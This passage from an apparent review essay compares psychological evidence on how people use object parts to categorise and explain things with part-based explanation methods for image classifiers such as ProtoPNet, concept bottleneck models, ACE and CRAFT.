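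Murphy then measured how well each level separated its categories. Eleven students rated the similarity of pairs of patterns from 1 to 9. The differentiation of a level is the average similarity of two patterns in the same category at that level, minus the average similarity of two patterns that belong together only at the next level up:

$$D = \bar{s}_{\text{within}} - \bar{s}_{\text{between}}$$

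For the middle level this gives $6.5 - 2.2 = 4.3$, compared with $7.9 - 6.5 = 1.4$ for the lowest level and $2.2 - 1.7 = 0.5$ for the top level, so the middle level was the most differentiated. Eighteen other students learned nonsense names for all the categories, then saw a name followed by a pattern and pressed a button to indicate whether the two matched. They confirmed middle-level names fastest, in 688 milliseconds, compared with 776 for the lowest level and 779 for the top level.

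Two further experiments used drawings of invented tools, which did have parts. The top level divided the tools into pounders and cutters, and overall shape defined the middle level. With plain drawings, people were 51 milliseconds faster at the middle level than at the lowest, and 169 milliseconds faster than at the top. When Murphy gave each middle-level category its own colour and texture, the middle level's advantage over the lowest grew to 278 milliseconds. In the last experiment, he made colour, size and texture distinguish pounders from cutters instead. People then took 854 milliseconds at the top level and 881 at the middle level, a difference that was not reliable.

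Murphy concluded that parts are "neither necessary nor sufficient" for a basic level. People do list parts for basic-level categories, but he thought this probably reflects the world, where objects in the most useful categories happen to share parts. He also suggested that perception might pick out parts, as in Biederman's theory, and pass them to a learning process that gives them no more weight than other features.

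### The reply and the response

In *Parts and the basic level in natural categories and artificial stimuli*, Tversky and Hemenway (1991) objected that the paper patterns were more like postage stamps than objects. The patterns had no use and, unlike chairs and tables, all had the same general shape. Visible features defined even the top-level categories, whereas people describe categories like tools and furniture mainly by function. Tversky and Hemenway argued that if the patterns resembled anything natural, even the top level was like a set of subordinate categories.

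They objected to the tool experiments for a different reason. If every chair were green with red stripes, people would find it harder to tell an armchair from a kitchen chair, but "chair" would be no more basic than before. Murphy's colours had likewise slowed people down at the lowest level without making them faster at the middle level. A tie between the top and middle levels also did not show that the basic level had disappeared.

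In *More on parts in object concepts*, Murphy (1991) replied that strange stimuli are mainly a problem when they produce strange results. His patterns had produced the usual basic-level effect in feature lists, similarity ratings and response times. Experimenters have to separate features that normally occur together to find out which features of natural categories cause the effect. Objecting that the patterns had no function means assuming that function matters, which was part of the question.

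He also accepted that his results were about how easily people could tell the categories apart, because that was his own explanation of the basic level. A level is basic only relative to the levels above and below it. "Piano" is compared with "musical instrument" and "grand piano", not with "chair", so making people slower at one level does change the advantage of another.

The two sides also disagreed about how to count parts. Tversky and Hemenway thought Murphy should have picked the parts out of the attributes people listed, instead of asking a separate group for parts. Murphy answered with figures from research on events, such as riding a train. One study had found 34 parts among the attributes people listed for a set of events. When he and a colleague asked people only for parts of the same events, the participants produced 338 entries. Asking for parts was therefore unlikely to have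 made his count too low. The comparison also shows that the number of parts in a description depends strongly on the question people are asked.

Murphy has the better argument on whether parts are necessary, because people learned categories with no important parts in common and one level still had the usual advantage. His evidence on whether parts are sufficient is weaker, because the last experiment produced a tie and used differences in colour and size that few real superordinate categories have. He conceded that it would be worth repeating the first experiments with more natural objects. None of his experiments tests whether parts help people infer what an object is for, so they don't challenge that claim in Tversky and Hemenway's account. Both sides accept Tversky and Hemenway's original finding.

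Parts are thus a natural way to describe a chair or a bird because they usually distinguish it from other things. Where colour or texture distinguishes a category better, this evidence gives no reason to think people would still describe it by its parts.

### Children

Young children learn words like "dog" and "chair" before "animal" or "poodle". If they learned such categories through parts, they should be able to deal with parts at least as early as they can sort whole objects. Kimchi (1993), in *Basic-level categorization and part-whole perception in children*, tested this with 40 children at a kibbutz in Israel.

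Each child did three tasks. First, the child sorted five photographs into two groups, such as three birds and two cars. Next, the child matched a drawing of a part, such as a beak, to one of five objects. Finally, the child chose which two of three photographed parts belonged to the same kind of thing, for example a beak and a wing but not a tyre. The table gives the average percentage of correct answers.

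| Group | Average age | Sorting objects | Matching parts to objects | Sorting parts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nursery school | 3 years 2 months | 65% | 42% | 52% |
| Kindergarten | 5 years 5 months | 94% | 75% | 68% |
| First grade | 7 years | 95% | 85% | 80% |
| Second grade | 8 years | 96% | 89% | 85% |

Kindergarteners could sort objects almost perfectly but still had trouble with parts. Kimchi concluded that attention to parts does not seem essential for children's basic-level categories. She describes the youngest children's scores on the part tasks as no better than chance, which is puzzling because guessing should give about 20% for matching parts and 33% for sorting them. The youngest children probably understood something about parts, though much less than about whole objects.

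The tasks may also have been unfair to the children, who rarely see a beak without a bird. Kimchi notes that children might use parts within a whole object without being able to think about a part on its own. Three-year-olds who were good at sorting objects were also good at the part tasks, but some may just have understood the instructions better. The study is good evidence that children can form these categories before they can reason about separate parts, but that reasoning is more demanding than using parts to recognize an object.

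### Words for the parts of new objects

People who list attributes for "chair" already have words for its parts. With an unfamiliar object, they have to decide what counts as a part. A row of five dials could be one part, five parts or a collection of circles and lines. In *Identifying concept libraries from language about object structure*, Wong, McCarthy and colleagues (2022) studied these choices with 465 participants and 2,000 computer-generated objects. Half were line drawings of vehicles, furniture, gadgets, and nuts and bolts. The other half were block towers that looked like bridges, houses, castles and cities.

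Each participant wrote step-by-step instructions for drawing or building ten objects from one of these eight families, using one box for what to add and another for where to put it. People generally wrote longer instructions for more complicated objects, but they didn't list every line or block. They used words that suited the family, such as "drawer" and "knob" for furniture, even though nobody had told them what the family was. They might call the same circle a knob on one object and a wheel on another.

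To explain which parts people named, Wong and colleagues treated each object as a short computer program and a vocabulary of parts as a library of commands. The simplest library has only basic shapes, so a program for a house must place every block. A richer library adds commands for larger units, such as a window, and the richest has commands for very large units, up to almost entire objects. Large commands make programs shorter, but the library has to store more of them. The total cost of a library $\mathcal{L}$ is its size plus the average length of the programs written in it:

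$$C_{\mathcal{L}} = |\mathcal{L}| + \frac{1}{N}\sum_{\pi}|\pi_{\mathcal{L}}|$$

Here $N$ is the number of objects in the family and $|\pi_{\mathcal{L}}|$ is the length of one object's program. In an invented example, drawing a typical vehicle with a library of 10 basic shapes takes 60 commands, for a total of 70. Adding 8 commands for parts like wheels and windows cuts the program to 20 commands and the total to 38. Adding another 30 commands for whole vehicles cuts the program to 5 commands but expands the library to 48, raising the total to 53, so medium-sized parts are the best compromise.

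Wong and colleagues then tested which library best matched what people wrote. They used a simple translation model that learned how often each word went with each command, then predicted the words for objects it hadn't seen. In most families, libraries of intermediate complexity, with parts such as wheels and windows, predicted the words best. These libraries also tended to have the lowest cost. The researchers suggest that parts may have a basic level of their own, much as object categories do.

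This is better evidence about spontaneous part names than the attribute lists, because people were describing unfamiliar objects that they could see. However, the researchers built the candidate libraries from the same hierarchy of parts used to generate the objects, so they compared only a few of the possible ways to divide each object. The task also encouraged people to mention parts, since it's hard to tell someone how to build a house without naming its parts. Wong and colleagues expect that people would need less detail if they only had to say which object they meant.

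People had to say where each part went, so their instructions included relations. But the analysis used only the words for what to add, so it shows which parts people name but not how they describe the arrangement.

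## Do people cite parts when they explain why an object belongs to a category?

Attribute lists and building instructions are descriptions, so they can't show whether people cite parts as reasons. A description of a cat can include anything true of it, such as its four legs, but having four legs doesn't explain why the animal is a cat and not a dog.

"Why is that a cat?" can also mean either "How can you tell?" or "What makes it a cat?" Evidence such as pointed ears or whiskers answers the first question. The answer to the second might be that its parents were cats, which a photograph doesn't show. Explanations of image classifiers are supposed to identify the evidence the program used, but most of the psychology research is about what makes something a member of its category.

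*Individual differences in explanation strategies for image classification* is closer to the classifier's situation, because its participants had to explain why an image belonged to a category. Those whose attention ranged widely over the image used more visual information in their explanations, while those with a more focused strategy included more conceptual information. This finding doesn't show how often people name parts, since visual information can also include colour and texture.

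### What the object is for

Lin and Murphy (1997) tested whether the importance of a part depends on what people believe about an object's use. They taught adults about an unfamiliar object with several parts. Half learned that it was for hunting, and the other half heard a story about fertiliser in which a different part did the main job. Participants then decided whether altered versions belonged to the same category. *Effect of background knowledge on object categorization and generalization in preschool children* (Gelaes, Detiffe and Thibaut, 2003) reports that they accepted an altered object about four times as often when it kept the part that mattered in the story they had heard.

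Gelaes and colleagues repeated the experiment with 30 students and 60 children aged three to five. Their object, a "puk", was a pole with a loop at one end and a metal container at the other. Some participants learned that people catch fish in the container, and others learned that people close shutters by hooking the loop over a catch. The table gives the percentage who said that each altered object was still a puk.

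| Altered object | Adults, fishing | Adults, shutters | Age 3, fishing | Age 3, shutters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Container but no loop | 87% | 0% | 93% | 67% |
| Loop but no container | 7% | 87% | 20% | 73% |
| Container in a new shape, no loop | 77% | 0% | 50% | 17% |
| Loop in a new shape, no container | 3% | 87% | 20% | 33% |
| Both parts, but the pole too short or replaced by string | 87% | 63% | 93% | 93% |

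The adults had all seen the same puk, so their opposite answers came from the story. They also mostly accepted a part with a completely new shape if it could still do its job, whereas three-year-olds accepted such parts much less often. Yet most adults accepted a puk with a pole made of string, which would be hard to fish with. They seem to have checked for the important part more than they checked whether the whole object would work.

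However, the experimenters had made the crucial part conspicuous by giving a function only to that part. They did this because younger children in earlier trials got confused when every part had one. The results show that people rely on a part after hearing what it does, but they don't show that people would have worked out its importance themselves. Participants also answered only yes or no, so we have to infer their reasons.

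Other research also suggests that function matters. In *The role of the structure of parts and of the overall object* (2006), even young children extended a new name to an object consisting of a single functional part, and disregarded objects that could not perform the function. *Beyond the Shape of Things* describes earlier findings that older children and adults put function before shape when they know the function, while younger children usually go by shape. Shape is often a good guide to function but can mislead, as with slippers that look like rabbits. The balance may also depend on culture. In *Part-whole categorization is culture-specific*, Tilbe, Bohnemeyer and colleagues (2017) pitted shape against function in a task about the parts of objects.

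A reason like "because of the handle" is therefore ambiguous. As Tversky and Hemenway observed, part names often refer to both an appearance and a function. A speaker who mentions a handle may mean that the object has a curved strip on its side or that it has a part people can lift it by. A classifier that responds to the curved strip could produce the same sentence without representing anything about lifting.

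### Drawing to explain and drawing to show

People also talk about parts differently when they are explaining an object rather than describing it. Huey, Lu and colleagues (2023), in *Visual explanations prioritize functional properties at the expense of visual fidelity*, illustrate the difference with a bicycle. "A bicycle has two wheels, pedals, and a chain" only describes the bicycle, while an explanation of how it works has to mention that the chain carries power from the pedals to the wheel.

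The researchers showed 50 people videos of six invented machines made of gears, levers or pulleys. Half the moving parts in each machine could turn on a light bulb, and the other half looked similar but did nothing. After each video, participants drew the machine to help someone either operate it or recognise it. Each person made three drawings of each kind.

Explanatory drawings and depictions took about the same time and number of strokes. But in the explanations, 58% of the strokes showing moving parts went to parts that operated the light, compared with 42% in the depictions. Arrows and other symbols made up about a quarter of all strokes in the explanations and 1% in the depictions, although the paper's test did not find this difference statistically significant. People also drew moving parts larger and placed them less accurately when explaining.

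Huey and colleagues then gave the drawings to new participants. They picked the right machine from six photographs 65% of the time with an explanatory drawing and 82% of the time with a depiction. Explanatory drawings were more useful for choosing whether to push, pull or rotate something, with 43% correct compared with 26% for depictions. They did not help participants choose which part to operate, perhaps because they left out so much of the rest of the machine that the part was hard to locate.

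These drawings explain how a machine works, not why it belongs to a category, so the study is indirect evidence of how people justify categorising an object. Someone explaining how they recognised a machine might draw something closer to the depictions, because they would have identified it by its appearance. The experiment still shows that people choose and even distort parts to suit the purpose of an explanation. People may therefore have no single explanation of an object that an AI system could match.

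### When hidden features outweigh visible parts

In studies published in 1989, Frank Keil tested whether children think that changing an animal's visible parts turns it into a different animal. In one story, doctors used surgery and dye to make a skunk look like a raccoon but left its insides alone. Preschool children tended to say that it was now a raccoon, while second graders said it was a skunk that only looked like a raccoon. When Keil told similar stories about manufactured objects, such as a coffee pot rebuilt as a bird feeder, even the older children accepted that the object had become something new.

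Gelman and Wellman (1991), in *Insides and essences*, doubted that the preschoolers' answers showed a lack of understanding. Even adults find it hard to decide which of two species a surgically altered animal belongs to, and Keil had never changed an animal's insides while leaving its outside alone. They therefore asked 31 four- and five-year-olds about seven things whose insides matter, including a dog, an egg, a book and a car. For the dog, they asked what would happen if somebody took out its blood and bones, took off its fur, or had it stand up.

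The children said the thing would no longer be the same kind of thing in 72% of cases when it lost its insides, 35% when it lost its outside and 12% when it merely moved. They said it would stop working normally in 92%, 29% and 15% of cases, respectively. They correctly treated the contents of containers like a jar or a refrigerator as unimportant, so they weren't just saying that insides always matter.

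The comparison slightly favors insides, because the researchers removed only a thin outer layer, such as a car's paint, but took out the whole motor. They did this on purpose, to avoid removing anything essential along with the surface. The study shows that young children can give hidden parts, such as blood, bones and motors, priority over a visible surface. It does not show that they think parts are unimportant.

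Essentialism is the stronger belief that members of a category share an underlying nature that makes them what they are, even if nobody can say what it is. Gelman and Wellman told four-year-olds about a calf that grew up among pigs and never saw another cow, then asked whether its tail would be straight or curly and whether it would moo or oink. They concluded from this and related studies that four-year-olds have a firm grasp of inborn potential. Reviews such as *Psychological essentialism in children* (2004) and *Childhood essentialism* (2025) describe the same tendency to look for hidden features. In *Artifacts and essentialism*, Gelman (2013) extends the idea to manufactured objects, whose history can matter to people even though they cannot see it.

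But visible features still matter alongside hidden ones. Hampton's *Feature Integration in Natural Language Concepts* reports two experiments that set several kinds of information against each other. For manufactured objects, current function mattered more than appearance or the maker's intended function. For plants and animals, three things had similarly strong effects: the organism's appearance and behavior, an inner biological function, and the appearance and behavior of its offspring.

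People asked how they can tell that an animal in a photograph is a raccoon will probably still point to its mask and ringed tail, since the photograph doesn't show its bones or ancestry. They can treat these features as signs that the animal is a raccoon without believing that the features make it one. The evidence about insides is therefore compatible with people citing visible parts, but it counts against interpreting those parts as a definition of the category.

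### Causes and kinds

Woo-kyoung Ahn and her colleagues proposed a more general rule, the causal status effect, which says that a feature matters more to a category when it causes other features. In *Causal Status as a Determinant of Feature Centrality* (2000), they described invented animals called roobans, which eat fruit, have sticky feet and build nests in trees. Some participants also learned that eating fruit tends to cause the sticky feet, which allow the animals to build in trees. When an animal was missing one feature, these participants thought it was least likely to be a rooban if it didn't eat fruit and most likely if it didn't build nests in trees. Participants who saw only the list of features made no such distinction.

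This could explain why a motor matters more than paint. It also means the same part can be central in one category and incidental in another, depending on what people think it does. The rule has exceptions. Rehder and Hastie (2001) found in *Causal Knowledge and Categories* that when several features caused the same effect, people gave that effect the most weight.

In *Principled and Statistical Connections in Common Sense Conception*, Prasada and Dillingham (2006) studied which properties people think a thing has because of its kind. Most dogs have four legs, and many barns in the United States are red. People readily accepted that dogs have four legs by virtue of being the kind of thing they are, but were much less willing to say that barns are red for this reason. They also considered "because it is a dog" a good answer to why something has four legs, but "because it is a barn" a poor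 answer to why something is red. People also thought that a dog without four legs had something wrong with it.

In these examples the category explains the part, whereas a part-based explanation cites the part as evidence for the category. Both can be reasonable, just as smoke is evidence of a fire even though the fire causes the smoke. But the properties that people attribute to a thing's kind are not always the best evidence of that kind. Having four legs doesn't distinguish a dog from a cat, for example. Redness may help a driver pick out a barn from a mile away, so a classifier that relies on it could be using good evidence, even though people would hesitate to give it as a reason.

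### The alternative in view

People rarely give all their evidence. Tim Miller's *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence* (2019) reviewed research from philosophy, psychology and cognitive science and concluded that everyday explanations are selective, meaning that people pick one or two causes from many. It also concluded that they are contrastive, because a question like "Why is it a spider?" usually means "Why is it a spider and not something else?", even if the speaker doesn't name the alternative.

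Miller illustrates this with an imaginary program that labels pictures of spiders, beetles, bees and flies. Asked why a picture shows a spider and not a beetle, the program answers that the animal has eight legs, while beetles have six. The number of legs wouldn't explain why an animal is a bee and not a fly, since both have six, but the number of wings would, since a bee has four and a fly has two. The part worth mentioning for the same animal therefore depends on which alternative the questioner has in mind.

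The same reasoning applies to relations between parts. A cup differs from a plate in having a handle, so a person comparing the two can just mention the handle. If the alternative is a bucket, they also have to say where the handle is. Someone who leaves out the relation may know it but not need it for that comparison. An experimenter who compares a person's reasons with a machine's therefore has to give both the same alternative, or the reasons may differ only because the alternatives did.

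### Do people's reasons describe how they recognised the object?

A person's reason for a judgement can be useful to a listener without describing what produced the judgement. Nisbett and Wilson (1977), in *Telling More Than We Can Know*, argued that people often cannot observe the processes behind their own judgements. In one of their studies, passers-by chose the best of four identical pairs of nylon stockings laid out in a row. They chose the pair on the far right almost four times as often as the pair on the far left. No one mentioned position as a reason, and nearly everyone denied that it could have mattered.

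Nisbett and Wilson thought that people in this situation rely on shared ideas about what makes a good stocking. In several other studies, people who only read about an experiment gave much the same explanations as those who had taken part. If participants had observed their own thinking, one would expect them to know something that outsiders didn't.

Critics accepted many of the findings but thought the conclusion too broad. Smith and Miller (1978) objected that many of the experiments compared groups that were treated differently, a difference no participant could have noticed. Ericsson and Simon (1980), in *Verbal Reports as Data*, argued that people can report accurately on what they are attending to, especially if they speak during the task or immediately afterwards. Newell and Shanks (2014) offered another explanation of the stocking choices, in which a shopper compares the pairs from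 left to right, prefers the latest pair unless it seems worse, and so ends up with the last one. Position would then affect the choice only indirectly, and the shopper may be right to say that the pair seemed better made.

Choice-blindness experiments avoid some of these objections by changing the outcome of a choice. Johansson, Hall and colleagues (2005) showed 120 people pairs of photographs of women's faces and asked which face was more attractive. On some trials, the experimenter used sleight of hand to give them the photograph they had rejected and asked why they had chosen it. Participants noticed no more than about a quarter of the swaps. Some justified the choice by citing a feature that only the rejected face had, such as earrings, which cannot have been their reason for choosing the other face.

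Petitmengin and colleagues (2013) repeated the experiment but had a trained interviewer help some participants recall how they had made their choice. These participants noticed 80% of the swaps, so people may have more access to their decisions than their first answers suggest. A preference between two similar faces is also much less stable than a judgement that something is a cat, and everybody would notice if an experimenter swapped a photograph of a cat for one of a dog.

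The studies of stockings and faces are therefore weak evidence about categories. *Specializing the Operation of an Explicit Rule* (Allen and Brooks, 1991) is more relevant. Participants learned to sort drawings of invented animals by an explicit rule about features such as leg length and body shape. Although the rule always gave the right answer, they made more mistakes on new animals that closely resembled a practice animal from the other category. If they had cited the rule as their reason, they would have left out the influence of that resemblance.

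Ericsson and Simon's defence of self-report probably applies better to slow identifications than to fast ones. A beginner who checks a sparrow's wing bars against a field guide attends to each part in turn, and can truthfully report doing so. But Tanaka and Taylor's bird experts confirmed a species in under a second, and people in Biederman and Blickle's experiments relied partly on corners to name objects they had only glimpsed. Asked how they recognised a cup, people would probably mention the handle rather than the corners where the cup's edges meet. That answer may be true, but it leaves out how they found the handle.

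A model could therefore match human explanations without matching human recognition. For example, a system trained on thousands of reasons people have given for calling animals cats may learn to mention ears and whiskers when appropriate, while its label depends on the texture of the fur. A model could also use edges, corners and parts much as people do, yet give an explanation that no person would offer if it accurately reported all of them.

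## How do machine-learning methods build explanations from parts?

Some image classifiers calculate their answer from parts, so a part-based explanation records steps in that calculation. Other methods start with a trained classifier and look for parts in its internal activity. The methods also combine parts by different rules, and the rule determines whether an explanation can describe how the parts are arranged. The photograph of a red-bellied woodpecker that Chen and colleagues used to demonstrate ProtoPNet can illustrate most of these methods.

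### Matching patches to prototypes

ProtoPNet begins with a convolutional network, which applies the same small filters all over a picture. The network reduces a picture of 224 by 224 pixels to a grid of 7 by 7 cells, each holding a list of 128, 256 or 512 numbers that describe one region. ProtoPNet also stores 10 prototypes for each of the 200 species in CUB. Each prototype is a list of the same length, so the program can measure its distance from any cell's list.

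For each prototype $p_j$, ProtoPNet measures the distance to all 49 cells, converts the distances into similarities and keeps only the highest:

$$s_j(x) = \max_{z}\; \log\frac{\lVert z - p_j\rVert^2 + 1}{\lVert z - p_j\rVert^2 + \epsilon}$$

Here $z$ runs over the cells of picture $x$, and $\epsilon$ is a small constant that keeps the score finite. If $\epsilon$ is 0.0001, for example, a perfect match scores 9.2, a squared distance of 0.01 scores 4.6 and a squared distance of 1 scores 0.7. In the woodpecker photograph, the best match for a prototype of a red-bellied woodpecker's head was the bird's head, with a score of 6.499. The best match for a wing prototype was its wing, with 4.392. ProtoPNet then computes a logit, the score for a species before conversion into a probability, as a weighted sum:

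$$\text{logit}_k(x) = \sum_j w_{kj}\, s_j(x)$$

If both weights were exactly 1, the head and wing would add 10.891 to the logit for red-bellied woodpecker. ProtoPNet calculates logits for the other 199 species in the same way and chooses the species with the highest logit.

Chen and colleagues trained the network on species names alone, without labels for parts such as heads or wings. They first adjusted the convolutional network and the prototypes together, so that each picture would tend to have at least one cell close to a prototype of its own species and cells far from the prototypes of other species. They then moved each prototype onto the nearest cell from a training picture of its species, which is why ProtoPNet can illustrate a prototype with a real patch. Finally, they adjusted the weights, pushing those between a species and other species' prototypes towards zero, so that the network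 relies less on reasoning such as "it must be a woodpecker because it doesn't look like a sparrow".

This training does not require the ten prototypes of a species to cover ten different parts. Chen and colleagues found that the three prototypes nearest to a picture of a Florida jay were all wings, and the three nearest to a picture of a cardinal were all heads. The box that ProtoPNet draws around a matching region is approximate. It encloses the pixels in the top 5% of an enlarged similarity map, but the numbers in a cell can depend on pixels outside the box, which is one source of leakage.

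ProtoPNet loses little accuracy by using prototypes. With six underlying networks, it correctly identified 76.1% to 80.2% of cropped bird pictures, compared with 74.6% to 82.3% for the same networks without prototypes. However, taking the maximum over the 49 cells discards the position of the match, so the head prototype would score just as highly if the same list of numbers appeared in a cell below the wing.

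### Taking a vote among training pictures

COMiX, by Sivaprasad and colleagues, also compares a new picture with training pictures, but it counts votes. It uses a B-cos network, in which a unit responds strongly only if its input is well aligned with its weights. For a given picture $x$, the network's layers together are equivalent to multiplying the pixels by a single matrix, $W(x)$. Each row of the matrix produces one feature and shows how much each pixel contributed to it, so a heat map of the feature comes from the calculation itself.

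To classify the woodpecker picture, COMiX first finds the training picture with the most similar features overall and uses its species as a provisional label. It then selects the few features that are most informative about whether a picture shows that species. For each selected feature, it finds the training pictures with the closest values and notes their species. The most common species becomes the final label. The explanation shows the region behind each feature in the new picture next to the corresponding regions in the training pictures.

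Suppose COMiX selects five features and finds one training picture for each. If four of the pictures show red-bellied woodpeckers and one shows a downy woodpecker, the vote is four to one for the red-bellied woodpecker, no matter how closely the downy woodpecker picture matches. ProtoPNet uses a weighted sum instead, so one excellent match can outweigh several mediocre ones.

The provisional label strongly influences the result because it determines which features are counted in the vote. The label comes from comparing whole pictures, and the pairs of matching regions don't show that comparison. Sivaprasad and colleagues prove that two pictures with the same explanation must get the same prediction, but the proof assumes that every vote agrees with the provisional label.

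### Putting named concepts before the answer

ProtoPNet and COMiX show regions but don't name them. Koh, Nguyen and colleagues (2020), in *Concept Bottleneck Models*, instead had a network predict a fixed set of named concepts, and let it choose the species only from those predictions:

$$\hat{y} = f(g(x))$$

For birds, $g$ is an image network that outputs scores for 112 yes-or-no attributes, such as whether the wing is black or the beak has a certain shape. A single linear layer, $f$, then computes a weighted sum of these scores for each species. The woodpecker might get high scores for a red crown and a striped back, which would raise the total for red-bellied woodpecker. A concept bottleneck does not locate either attribute in the image.

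Its main advantage is that a person can change a concept and run $f$ again. If the predicted species changes when the person replaces "red crown" with "black crown", the crown score affected the prediction. Koh and colleagues simulated people correcting the model by replacing predicted attributes with the true ones, in groups such as all the possible wing colours. Correcting several groups made the species predictions considerably more accurate.

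They compared three ways of training the two stages. In the independent version, $f$ learns from the correct attributes, and in the sequential version it learns from the predictions of $g$. In the joint version, both stages learn together, so training can change what the concept scores of $g$ represent if that helps identify the species. The error rate for species was 24.0% for the independent version, 24.3% for the sequential version, 19.9% for the joint version, and 17.5% for an ordinary network. Some of the joint version's extra accuracy may therefore come from information that doesn't belong to the named concepts.

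The attribute labels also describe species more than individual photographs. CUB's annotations are noisy, so Koh and colleagues replaced them with a majority vote within each species. If annotators had marked more than half of the crows as having black wings, every crow was given that label. A network can match these labels by recognising a crow by any means and then predicting black wings. *Auditing Where Concept Bottleneck Accuracy Comes From on CUB* (2026) reports that classifiers given the true annotations of each picture identify only about 37% of birds correctly, although models of this type usually score above 70%.

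But the concepts do affect what the network learns. Koh and colleagues pasted each species onto one kind of background for training, such as a forest path, and a different kind for testing. The error rate rose to 62.7% for the ordinary network but only to 48.2% for the joint version. Many species share an attribute such as black wings, so it appeared against many backgrounds in training, and the network was less likely to associate it with any one of them.

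### Finding concepts in a finished classifier

Prototype networks and concept bottlenecks are new classifiers, so they can't explain one that is already in use. ACE, introduced in *Towards Automatic Concept-based Explanations* (2019), looks for concepts in an existing classifier without changing it. It cuts up pictures of one class, feeds the segments to the classifier and groups those that produce similar internal activity. It then discards segments that fit their group poorly and measures how sensitive the classifier's score for the class is to each group's concept.

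*ConceptExplainer* (2022), an interactive tool built partly on ACE, takes 50 pictures of a class by default and cuts each one three times, into 15, 50 and 80 segments. It then sorts the resulting segments, about 7,250 in total, into 10 groups. For woodpeckers, one group might contain mostly red crowns and another mostly bark. A person has to look through each group and decide what its segments have in common, which may not be a part of the object.

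*CRAFT* (2023) describes a method that avoids some of ACE's restrictions. In ACE a segment can belong to only one group, and the plain colour that fills the space around it may itself affect the classifier. CRAFT uses rectangular crops and lets each crop contain several concepts in different amounts. It collects pictures to which the classifier gave a particular label, including mistaken ones, since the aim is to explain the classifier and not the true category. It then arranges the activity produced by the crops in a matrix $A$, with one row per crop, and looks for two smaller matrices without negative numbers:

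$$A \approx U W^{\top}$$

Each column of $W$ is a concept, and each row of $U$ records how much of each concept a crop contains. A crop of the woodpecker's head against a tree might contain 0.8 of a "red crown" concept and 0.5 of a "bark" concept, though CRAFT doesn't name the concepts. Because $U$ and $W$ have no negative entries, concepts can only add to one another. If a concept seems to mix several things, CRAFT takes the 10% of crops that contain the most of it and repeats the analysis at an earlier layer to find narrower concepts.

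To estimate importance, CRAFT randomly changes the amounts of the concepts and records how the output $Y$ varies. The total Sobol index of concept $i$ is the share of the variance that remains, on average, when every other concept is held fixed:

$$S_i = \frac{\mathbb{E}\big[\operatorname{Var}(Y \mid \text{all concepts except } i)\big]}{\operatorname{Var}(Y)}$$

For example, a simple cup detector might output 1 if it finds both a body and a handle, and 0 otherwise. If each concept is present half the time, independently of the other, each has a total index of 2/3, half from the concept alone and half from its interaction with the other. A weight in a simple sum would not capture this interaction. But the index is one number per concept, so it doesn't show which other concept the handle interacts with, or where the handle is.

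CRAFT also leaves out position on purpose. *CRAFT* criticises an earlier method for treating grass at the top of a picture and grass at the bottom as different concepts. Ignoring position is reasonable for grass, but if the same principle applies to handles, a concept found this way will not distinguish a handle at the side from one over the top.

### Starting from a list of words

The method in *Naming the Concepts Classifiers Rely On* (Akash, Bhusal and colleagues, 2026) starts with named concepts, whereas users of ACE or CRAFT have to name the concepts afterwards. For each class, a large language model proposes concepts, such as "pointy ears", "green eyes" and "whiskers" for a cat, and a filter reduces them to 25. To estimate where each concept appears, the method draws a small red circle at one location after another and uses CLIP, a model trained to match pictures with text, to measure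 how well each marked picture matches the phrase.

These estimates form a matrix $S$, with a row for each location and a column for each phrase. The method keeps $S$ fixed and learns only the matrix $W$ that best rebuilds the classifier's own activity:

$$\bar{A} \approx S W^{\top}$$

So each column of $W$ has a name from the beginning. For a new picture, the method keeps $W$ fixed and calculates how much of each concept it needs to rebuild the activity at each location. The explanation is a ranked list of phrases, each with a heat map and a percentage.

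The percentage is the concept's share of the rebuilt activity, not its share of the class's logit. A concept could account for much of the activity yet barely affect the decision if the classifier's last layer gives that activity little weight. Akash and colleagues therefore need separate tests, adding and removing concepts to see how the prediction changes.

The words in these explanations come from a language model trained on text written by people, so its list for "cat" will resemble what people say about cats. The classifier influences how much weight "pointy ears" receives, but the language model supplied the phrase. The resemblance is therefore no evidence that the classifier divides up a cat as people do.

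### Turning sufficient regions into rules

Rathore and Tadepalli (2025), in *Generating Part-Based Global Explanations Via Correspondence*, also start with human words, but a person attaches them to regions of pictures. For the bird and car datasets, they labelled parts such as head, beak, wings and chest in 15% of each class's pictures. To label a new picture, the method finds a similar labelled one and matches regions by appearance and relative position. On a separate dataset that already had part labels, it correctly labelled 84% of regions on average.

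The next step tests the classifier. The method divides a picture into small regions and searches for a set that is enough to keep the classifier's score high when it blurs everything else. If $\pi_c(x)$ is the score for class $c$ on the whole picture and $N$ is the set of visible regions, the requirement is

$$\pi_c(N) > 0.9\,\pi_c(x)$$

The set must also be minimal, so that also blurring any one of its regions would take the score below the threshold. One picture can have several such sets. For example, the classifier might recognise the woodpecker from its head and wing, or from its wing and tail. The method translates the regions into part names, so each set becomes a rule such as "head and wing".

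To describe a whole class, the method repeatedly picks the rule that covers the most photographs not yet covered. Suppose there are ten photographs of a species. "Head and wing" is sufficient in photographs 1 to 6, "head and beak" in 4 to 8, and "wing and tail" in 8 to 10. The method first picks "head and wing". Of the four photographs left, "wing and tail" covers three and "head and beak" covers two, so the method picks "wing and tail" next and then uses "head and beak" for photograph 7. The resulting logical formula is (head and wing) or (wing and tail) or (head and beak). This greedy procedure is fast but doesn't always find the shortest list of rules.

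Rathore and Tadepalli also produced rules that describe relations between parts, such as "the head is above the body" or "the head is adjacent to the wing". These rules are closer than a list of parts to a description that could distinguish the cup from the bucket. On birds and cars, the relational rules covered more test pictures than rules that only named parts, but they did not on ImageNet, a large dataset of everyday categories.

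But the method identifies the relations in the picture only after it has found the sufficient regions. It never tests whether moving the head below the body lowers the score. Most photographs of birds show the head above the body, so a rule with that relation will cover many pictures whether or not the classifier is sensitive to it. "Left of" is even less informative, because it often depends only on which way the bird is facing. The experiment supports the claim that these regions are enough for the classifier, but not that the classifier uses the relation between them.

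### Logical formulas for single neurons

A logical formula can also describe a single neuron in a network instead of a whole decision. Mu and Andreas (2020), in *Compositional Explanations of Neurons*, studied 512 neurons in a network that recognises scenes. They used pictures whose pixels people had labelled with 1,105 concepts, including objects, parts and colours. For each neuron, they marked the 0.5% of pixels where it responded most strongly, then searched for a formula that picked out the same pixels.

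They scored a formula by its intersection over union, which is the number of pixels marked by both the neuron and the formula, divided by the number marked by either:

$$\text{IoU} = \frac{|\text{neuron} \cap \text{formula}|}{|\text{neuron} \cup \text{formula}|}$$

In an invented example, a neuron marks 100 pixels and "water" covers 150, with 50 pixels in common. The score is 50/200, or 0.25. If "water and not blue" covers only 80 pixels but still includes those 50, the score rises to 50/130, or 0.38.

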